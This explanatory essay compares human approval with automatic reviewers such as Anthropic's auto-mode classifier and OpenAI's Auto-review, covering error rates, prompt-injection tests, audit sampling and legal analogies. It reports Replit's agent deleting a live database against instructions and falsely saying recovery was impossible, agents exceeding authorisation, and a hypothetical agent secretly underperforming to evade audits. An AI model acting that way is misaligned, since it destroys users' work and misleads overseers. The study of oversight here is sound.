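If every alert still unanswered after an hour passed to a backup nurse who always answered within 30 minutes, every alert would be answered within 90 minutes. In practice, 27% of alerts had no answer after three hours. TREWS produced about 43 alerts a day across the five hospitals, and about 20 of those would reach the backup nurse, so one nurse on duty could probably cover all five hospitals.

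Some unanswered alerts will be for patients whose treatment has already begun, because a busy clinician may treat a patient without filling in the form. The backup nurse should check for that first, which takes only a moment.

The backup nurse also needs the authority to act. A standing order might allow blood tests, but antibiotics usually need a physician, so the hospital has to name a second physician who will answer if the first doesn't. Otherwise the nurse may only be able to leave the first physician another message, which doesn't help the patient.

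## Automatic reviewers for coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can use a second model as an automatic reviewer. It can serve many agents at once, whereas a hospital that wants a faster first reviewer has to hire a nurse, who can read only one patient's record at a time.

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. It began as a research preview that users had to switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic started making it the default in Claude Code, and recent versions start new sessions in it on nearly every plan. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex.

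### The path of one command

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent finds some on the server the whole team shares and proposes to delete them, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this example from the company's incident log.

1. Fixed rules: Claude Code first applies the user's rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about, though it sets aside the broadest allow-rules. It then lets most reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead. Listing the branches passes at this stage, but deleting them from the server needs review.
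2. Fast check: a model called the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then answers yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. Slow check: if the fast check objects, the classifier goes through the same material again and reasons before it decides. Here it should block, because the request was vague and the deletion may be permanent.
4. Another route: the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. It could delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones they meant.
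5. Return to a person: after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain hostile instructions. The disadvantage is that it has less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

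Three false alarms in a row should almost never happen by chance, since the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March tests. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. At the same false-alarm rate, however, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session may return to a person even if nothing is wrong.

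### When no human is present

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work the next morning. If such an agent reaches the limit in an ordinary session, it has to wait until the user comes back.

Claude Code sometimes runs without a screen where it can ask a person for approval. In March, it ended these runs when they reached the limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. It also refuses the action if the classifier returns no answer. The timeout default is therefore refusal, which seems right for a tool whose work can usually wait until morning.

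Letting the run continue avoids losing a night's work to a few false alarms, but it removes a safeguard. Suppose an agent keeps proposing versions of the same dangerous action, and the classifier has a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one goes through is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. The real figures may be lower, because the classifier will often give similar attempts the same result. An agent that works unattended should also have a sandbox, which limits the harm even when the classifier misses a dangerous action.

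### The error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates in March, for the fast check alone and for both checks together.

| Test set | What the rate counts | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
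| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the slow check makes the classifier miss more dangerous actions but block far fewer harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the fast check alone would miss fewer than one and block about 850 harmless actions. With both checks, the classifier would miss one or two dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five out of six blocks would still be false alarms, so it makes sense for the agent to try another route instead of stopping each time.

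The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company acknowledged at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

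The classifier now runs on a newer model by default, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the agent's own requests. When a command could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code reports to the classifier whether any exists. The classifier also gets information about whether a code repository is public or private.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested some of these changes. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks to learn from, then tested the improved classifier on other attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates can't be compared with the 17% in March, because Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the classifier, while the 52 cases were agents' ordinary mistakes. Anthropic did not repeat the test on ordinary mistakes in its August article, so it is unclear how much that rate has improved.

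### People against the classifier

For the August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

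The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

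Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but testers who click through quickly see more prompts, so careless testers may make up more of the later group. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing of the swap or compared the same people over time.

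Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### Would programmers do better in their own code?

The test probably understates how well programmers review commands in their own work. A tester loses nothing if a command wipes a practice project, and may reasonably assume that a test environment is safe. Programmers who could lose a month of their own work have more reason to read the prompt, and they know which files matter. The test also suited the classifier, because a model that compares commands with the user's request can easily recognise a clearly dangerous command unrelated to that request.

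But to match the classifier, programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands in their own code as the testers did. Some people who read every prompt may manage that, but the average user seems unlikely to. Many users do not review commands at all. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, a reviewer that misses one dangerous command in nine is a clear improvement.

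Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work longer, so outside tests matter. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI security, agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about hostile instructions.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

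Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more carefully.

The comparison is somewhat unclear because nearly all single actions are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Rejecting a plan also often just means asking for changes, since the option in Claude Code is to keep planning and tell the agent what to do differently. A user might choose it just to get a different file name. The rejection rates show that people take part in planning, but not that they notice dangers in a plan. Anthropic could test whether they do by repeating the August experiment with a dangerous step in the plan.

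There are still good reasons to prefer plans. A plan usually arrives soon after the user has typed the request, when they are likely to be at the keyboard, so review latency is short. The user also judges a plan by what they want done, which is what they know best. Understanding a single command may take technical knowledge, and the user may see dozens in an hour.

A plan can't list everything the agent will do. If a test fails or a password is missing, the agent has to improvise, and that may be when it does something the user didn't authorize. Claude Code now offers to start auto mode as soon as the user approves a plan, so the classifier checks the agent's steps after a person has checked the goal.

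Companies that still rely on step-by-step approval should check whether it works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes rejecting a firm's claim about how autonomous its agent is if the approval logs show that people accept actions reflexively. Approvals of long commands within a second would probably prove this, but a high approval rate alone would not.

### Harm in real sessions

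Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged all of them for review, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a system that customers depend on. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

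This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because the figures leave out every session that the software did not flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Auto mode would be worse whenever the software flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

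The users also chose their own mode, and people who work on important systems have reason to choose manual approval. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends doing this. Manual sessions may therefore have had more opportunities for serious harm, even if users reviewed the actions well. But auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give the agent more time to do something wrong.

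The grading could also favour auto mode. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will grade sessions containing that harm as harmless. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used would help show whether this happened.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. The researchers wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of routine work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Each environment contained things the user had authorised the agent to change and similar things it had to leave alone.

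The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of those. Its fixed rules let some through without review, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked.

The test sets explain much of the difference from Anthropic's figures.

| | Anthropic, March | Anthropic, August | Ji and colleagues |
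|---|---|---|---|
| Where the dangerous actions came from | Real mistakes that somebody noticed | Clearly dangerous commands put into prompts | Ambiguous requests written for the test |
| Number of dangerous actions | 52 | 1,053 | 142 |
| Share missed | 17% | 11% | 81% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their result is not comparable with the 17% and does not contradict it. The classifier's miss rate at a company depends on that company's mix of work. If a fifth of the company's dangerous actions came from requests as ambiguous as those in the study, and the rest resembled Anthropic's March cases, the classifier would miss about 30% of them.

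The false alarms are at least as worrying. The classifier blocked 32% of the authorised actions it checked and 30% of the unauthorised ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling them apart. The false-alarm figure may be somewhat too high, because agents sometimes retried a blocked command in several parts and each part counted separately.

When the setting was more sensitive, auto mode's classifier blocked 35% of authorised actions, up from 9%, but still missed 75% of unauthorised ones, down from 88%. The extra caution did little to make up for not knowing what the user meant. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

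Auto mode hardly changed how many tasks the agent completed safely. The rate was 32.8% with it and 29.7% without any reviewer, a difference of about four tasks in 128. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

This study also used a model as its judge, though a person checked 50 of the judgements and agreed with 44. It tested one agent on artificial tasks, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Repeating the study on the current version would show whether the newer model and the extra information help with ambiguous requests.

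### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex uses its reviewer more sparingly, since the agent works in a sandbox and Auto-review checks only the actions that need to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of this restriction with 10,000 actions at OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
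| Auto-review approved it | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Over 10,000 actions, Codex would have asked the user 720 times with manual approval, instead of three times. Most of the actions needed no review by a person or a second model because the sandbox already limited what they could do.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but it isn't evidence of safety, because users may have approved requests without reading them. To test safety, OpenAI used artificial cases in which the agent went too far, and Auto-review refused 90.3% of them. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's August study, but the cases were different, so the similar figures don't show that the two reviewers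 are equally good.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer can see the output of the agent's commands and can look up missing facts. Anthropic withholds such output from its own classifier. OpenAI's reviewer should therefore understand more of the situation, but it may be easier to mislead with text an attacker has planted.

Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that the review timed out and that this does not prove the action unsafe. This is better than reporting a rejection, as Cursor did when a user failed to answer. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but Auto-review checks it again and may still refuse.

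OpenAI's published figures date from April, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.1 of Codex on 18 November and shows that OpenAI was still changing the reviewer around then, so the current error rates could be quite different.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the only direct comparison of the two products here. The comparison tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and ran 72 scenarios ten times each.

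| | Successful attacks with the reviewer | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |

Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode had a perfect score, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so we can learn little about the classifier from this test. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

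### What a machine reviewer can't decide

An automatic reviewer largely removes the delay that makes human approval fail. It doesn't take breaks, and 300 requests that arrive together don't have to wait for ten people to work through them. It also checks the last command of a long session as closely as the first. For a step with a short action window and a clear right answer, it is probably a better reviewer than most people answering approval prompts.

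The reviewer can look for permission in what the user has written, but it can't give permission on the user's behalf. Anthropic now requires a user who wants to lift a block to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action. This should reduce mistaken consent, but it means the agent must again wait for a person. That wait is justified if only that person has the authority to decide.

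Some users keep part of that authority for themselves. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Such a message may be technically harmless but still commit him to something he never agreed to.

The reviewer also has only the information it is given, so it may treat a folder as clutter when it contains the only copy of a client's photographs. Claude Code's classifier respects limits that users state in conversation, but the software can drop those limits when it shortens a long conversation to save space. A fixed rule that forbids the action is more dependable. Judging a command by what it does instead of how it reads can also help. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several automatic approvers in a test system that rolls back the commands they block.

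Finally, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent. In the stress test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had named in March as the basis for its classifier. If a model misunderstands which jobs belong to the user, another copy may do the same. The study included no reviewer from another company, so it's unclear how many of the misses had this cause. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review offers no protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because its requests may look innocent.

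People should therefore still decide a few things, such as the plan and any action that affects customers or colleagues. Asking them less often may help them concentrate, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired. The remaining requests should look different from routine prompts and show what will change, who it will affect, and whether anyone can undo it.

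## Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Sometimes no reviewer, human or automatic, can answer before the action window closes. An after-the-fact audit can then replace prior approval, but only under these conditions:

- Someone can undo the action or compensate for the harm.
- The audit detects mistakes.
- It detects them before the damage spreads. A wrong price on a shop's website is easy to correct until customers have ordered at that price.
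- A person or company bears a consequence if the action was wrong, and so has a reason to prevent the next mistake.

### Comparing a mistake with a delay

If a reviewer asked beforehand would catch every mistake, and an audit would catch it in time to reverse it, acting first is better when

chance of a mistake × (harm nobody can undo + cost of reversal) < value lost by waiting.

Suppose an agent finds at night that a disk is almost full. Unless it frees some space, the morning's invoices will go out late, which would cost the company $100. It has a 2% chance of picking files somebody still needs. If it moves the files to an archive, a mistake causes $200 of disruption and takes $100 of staff time to reverse, so the expected loss is $6 and the agent should act. If it deletes them for good, a mistake costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $400 and it should wait for approval.

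The archive only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the company empties it. Suppose that happens after 30 days, and a mistake that nobody has found by then costs the full $20,000. If the audit catches 90% of mistakes, the expected loss is about $45 and acting first is still better, but at 70% the loss rises to about $124 and waiting is better. The audit has to catch at least 76% of mistakes to justify acting first.

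People who are asked to approve an action beforehand also miss mistakes. If they would catch only half, waiting for approval prevents only half of the expected loss, so the agent should compare $100 with half of each figure.

### The trades cancelled after 6 May 2010

A stock exchange can reverse a trade by cancelling it. During the crash that the futures market's five-second pause interrupted, some shares traded at absurd prices. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. The CFTC and SEC found that trades at such prices were often made against "stub quotes", which were offers that professional dealers kept far from the market price only to meet a rule that they must always offer to buy and sell.

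As the markets closed that afternoon, exchange officials agreed on which trades to cancel, according to the SEC. They chose trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010) puts the number of these trades at nearly 21,000.

Reversal was fairly easy because US share trades then took three days to settle, so the shares and the money had not yet changed hands. The clearing house, which settles trades between brokers, had to delay its evening processing, but its members made all their payments on time the next morning.

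Sellers just above the cutoff took large losses. Someone who sold a $50 share for $20.01 lost almost $30, but would have got the share back if the price had been two cents lower. In exchange-traded funds alone, 1,148 trades took place at 50% to 60% below the 2:40 price. Those sellers received about $7.7 million for shares that had been worth between $15 million and $19 million at 2:40.

Buyers whose trades were cancelled lost a bargain, and some could lose more. Suppose a trader bought a share for $15 and resold it for $45 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, the trader has to deliver a share they no longer own. If they buy a replacement for $50, they lose $5 instead of making $30.

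The cancellations also rescued short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and must buy them back later. Short sellers made about 70% of the sales to stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. Without the cancellations, anyone who had sold Accenture short for a cent would have had to pay thousands of times as much to buy it back.

### How uncertain reversal keeps buyers away

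During the crash, traders didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel. The SEC (2009) had approved common rules the previous October, partly to reduce this uncertainty. Under those rules, for an event involving several shares, the exchanges could not cancel trades less than 10% from the reference price, but they could choose a higher threshold. They chose 60% only after the crash.

Consider a trader who could buy a $50 share for $40 and quickly resell it for $44. If both trades stand, the trader gains $4. If the exchange cancels only the purchase and the price has returned to $50, the trader must buy a replacement share at that price and loses $6. The purchase is worthwhile only if the chance of cancellation is below 40%. With the cancellation threshold at 60% below $50, the purchase would have stood. A 15% threshold would have cancelled the purchase but not the resale, so a trader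 who feared that threshold had good reason to stay out.

FOW reports that traders whose systems had shut down considered the chance that trades would be cancelled when deciding what to do next. The regulators' final report, quoted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make people less willing to place orders. When buyers stay away, prices fall further and the exchanges have more trades to cancel. It is unclear how much this worsened the crash, because traders also doubted whether the prices they saw were real.

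In September 2010, the regulator approved fixed lines, which the SEC (2010) said would help traders manage their risks.

| Situation | Distance from the reference price at which exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| Trading pause in a share priced up to $25 | 10% |
| Trading pause in a share priced from $25 to $50 | 5% |
| Trading pause in a share priced above $50 | 3% |
| No pause, 5 to 19 securities affected | 10% |
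| No pause, 20 or more securities affected | 30% |

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) adds that exchanges should generally act within 30 minutes of detecting a bad trade. If the 30% threshold had applied on 6 May, the exchanges would have cancelled another 4,340 trades in exchange-traded funds.

The new rules still left some uncertainty because exchanges could choose which earlier price to measure from in the largest events. The investment company BlackRock objected that this might leave the process arbitrary. Another investor, Wellington Management, wanted the exchanges to focus on stopping erroneous orders before they became trades.

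Fixed thresholds for cancelling trades also make it harder for the party at fault to escape the loss. When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange applied the 30% threshold and cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

A company whose agents deal with outsiders needs a similar rule. If a supplier doesn't know whether an agent's order will still stand tomorrow, it may wait before shipping, and the company loses the speed it gained by acting first. The company could announce that it may cancel orders above $5,000 within an hour of placing them and that all other orders are final.

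### When police can search without a warrant

US search law has long had rules for when somebody may act without permission. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a judge's warrant to search a home. They may go in without one in an emergency, for example if somebody is about to destroy evidence. A court can later decide that there was no emergency and exclude what the police found from the trial.

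How quickly a judge can answer a warrant request affects whether there is an emergency. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), police had stopped a driver at about 2 a.m. and suspected he was drunk. He refused a breath test, so an officer took him to a hospital without trying to get a warrant, and staff drew his blood about 25 minutes after the stop. Missouri argued that such cases are always emergencies because the body steadily removes alcohol from the blood.

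The Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule and required courts to look at the circumstances of each case. It pointed out that most states now let officers apply for warrants remotely. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned a Kansas county where judges had emailed warrants back in less than 15 minutes. Blood alcohol falls by roughly 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour, so a 15-minute wait would lower the reading by at most 0.005 points. McNeely's reading was 0.154%, and the legal limit was 0.08%.

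The Court also noted that one officer can apply for the warrant while another drives the suspect to the hospital. Similarly, an agent can request approval while it is still preparing the action. An emergency exception written when approval took an hour should be reconsidered once an automatic reviewer can answer in seconds.

### Urgency that the police created

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the police may themselves have caused the emergency. Officers in Lexington were chasing a man who had just sold crack cocaine and lost sight of him in a passage between two apartments. They smelled marijuana at the door on the left, banged on it and shouted that they were the police. They heard people moving inside, thought somebody was destroying evidence, and kicked in the door. They found marijuana and cocaine, but the man they were chasing was in the apartment on the right,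 as a colleague had radioed after they left their cars.

Kentucky's highest court excluded the evidence because it found that the officers should have foreseen that knocking would lead the occupants to destroy it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. It held that police may rely on an emergency unless they created it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to do so. Knocking did not violate the amendment, because anyone may knock on a door.

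The Court rejected several stricter tests that lower courts had used. Some courts had asked whether officers created the emergency in bad faith, and others whether officers already had enough evidence to get a warrant. King's lawyers proposed asking whether the officers had made entry seem inevitable. The Court objected that under this test officers couldn't know how loudly they could knock, and judges could hardly ever tell afterwards whether a knock had been too loud.

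In her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that the urgency must already exist when the police arrive. In her view, people rarely destroy valuable drugs unless they fear discovery, so there was little risk of losing the evidence before the police knocked. Officers could have watched the building while a colleague got a warrant. She warned that police could now routinely knock, listen and break in without one.

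The majority had only assumed there was an emergency, and it sent that question back to Kentucky. The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) suggested that courts might respond by setting a stricter standard for what counts as an emergency. In 2012, the Kentucky court decided that prosecutors had not proved an emergency and excluded the evidence.

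### Who decides that an agent had no time to ask

An agent has to judge whether there is time to ask, because nobody else can do so quickly enough. But an auditor should check that judgement afterwards, using records the agent can't edit. The auditor needs to know when the agent first learned of the opportunity, when it expired, and how long reviewers usually take to answer.

Suppose an agent finds a cheap flight at 3 p.m., and the offer ends at 5. The user normally answers within 10 minutes. The agent spends almost two hours comparing hotels, then buys the ticket at 4:58 without asking, because there is no longer time. The majority's rule in *King* would allow this, since comparing hotels breaks no rule. Ginsburg's would not, because the agent had plenty of time to ask when it found the offer.

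Ginsburg's rule seems better for agents. The majority worried that judges couldn't reconstruct the details of a knock, but software can record to the second when an agent could have asked for approval. The rule also doesn't require anyone to prove what the agent intended. But agents will ask earlier and more often, sometimes about actions they later abandon, which adds to the reviewer's queue.

The auditor should judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. A court can exclude drugs found in a search without a warrant, because finding them doesn't prove that the police had good reason to skip the warrant. Likewise, the agent should have asked before buying the flight, even if it turns out to be exactly what the user wanted. If a company objects only when such purchases go wrong, its agent will keep buying without asking until one does.

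The consequence also has to fall on someone who can change the agent's behaviour. The company can withdraw the agent's permission to act in emergencies, but the agent can't compensate anybody. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a company using an agent can't excuse harm by calling the agent unpredictable, because published incidents have made that kind of harm foreseeable. They cite a Canadian tribunal's decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They consider it unsettled whether a company should be liable even if it took reasonable care.

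### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it not to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data, and the agent told him this was impossible. He tried anyway and recovered the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

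This mistake turned out to be reversible and was discovered quickly, but mostly by luck. Lemkin was watching closely and didn't believe the agent's claim that the data couldn't be restored. If he had believed it and started again from nothing, he would have lost the data even though a copy existed. A company should therefore do a practice restore before it lets an agent act first. It should also check how often the system saves a copy, because if it saves one every 24 hours, a restore can lose up to a day's work.

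Deleting the database also wasn't urgent. Lemkin would have lost little by waiting until he could approve the deletion, so there was no reason to let the agent act first, even with a good backup.

### Faults that an audit doesn't recognise

It is much harder to notice that an agent has done poor work on purpose than that it has deleted a database. For example, an agent that normally completes 16% of a company's hardest coding tasks might secretly hold back on one project and complete only 10% of equally hard tasks.

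An auditor who reads a single session may see only an agent that tried a hard problem and failed, as agents often do. The difference appears only when someone compares many similar tasks. If the tasks were independent, an auditor would need about 490 from that project and 490 from others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Audits can work better when people see the failures firsthand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered, so the company paused access. It built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. Such a monitor may detect harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. To detect that an agent is holding back, it would probably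 also need a comparison, such as the agent's work on a similar task for another project.

A company can estimate what share of faults its auditors catch by planting some. A bank, for example, might plant proposals that are wrong but harmless. If auditors find 40 of 50 planted faults, their detection rate is about 80%. The rate for real faults is probably lower, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to recognise.

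### How many actions to audit

Most companies can't have people review everything an agent does, so they audit a sample. If a share f of actions are faulty and the auditor recognises a share d of the faults, the chance of finding at least one fault in n randomly chosen actions is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ (f × d).

| Faulty actions | Audits needed if auditors recognise every fault | Audits needed if they recognise half |
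|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, an average of one in 1,000 is faulty, and the company audits 5% of all actions. At 50 audits a day, the company needs 60 days to reach 3,000 audits, and by then the agent will have taken about 60 faulty actions. Auditing every action would shorten this to three days, but at two minutes per audit it would require more than 33 hours of work a day.

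To choose a sampling rate, a company can start from the loss it could accept. On average, the number of faulty actions up to and including the first one caught is

1 ÷ (sampling rate × detection rate).

If auditors check a 5% sample of an agent's actions and recognise half of the faults they see, the agent will on average have taken 40 faulty actions by the time they catch one, however rare the faults are. If each faulty action does $50 of harm, the average loss is $2,000, which may be acceptable. At $20,000 each, the average loss is $800,000, and the company should require approval beforehand or enforce a limit that makes the action impossible.

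The sampling rate can vary by action. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily actions are hard to reverse or rely on a claim that there was no time to ask for approval, and these 20 include half of all faults. With 50 audits a day, the company could check all 20 and a random 30 of the others. Auditors would then see about 52% of faults, compared with 5% if the company chose all 50 at random.

The random part of the sample is still necessary, because the company may be wrong about which actions are dangerous. The agent should not be able to predict or choose which actions the auditors review. Auditing only complaints is not enough, because it misses every fault that nobody has noticed.

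Auditors also have to finish while the actions can still be reversed. In the example of the full disk, the company empties its archive after 30 days, so auditors who are six weeks behind may find every mistake but be unable to recover the files. The software should therefore show auditors the actions with the nearest reversal deadline first, and keep the archived files until somebody has completed the audit.
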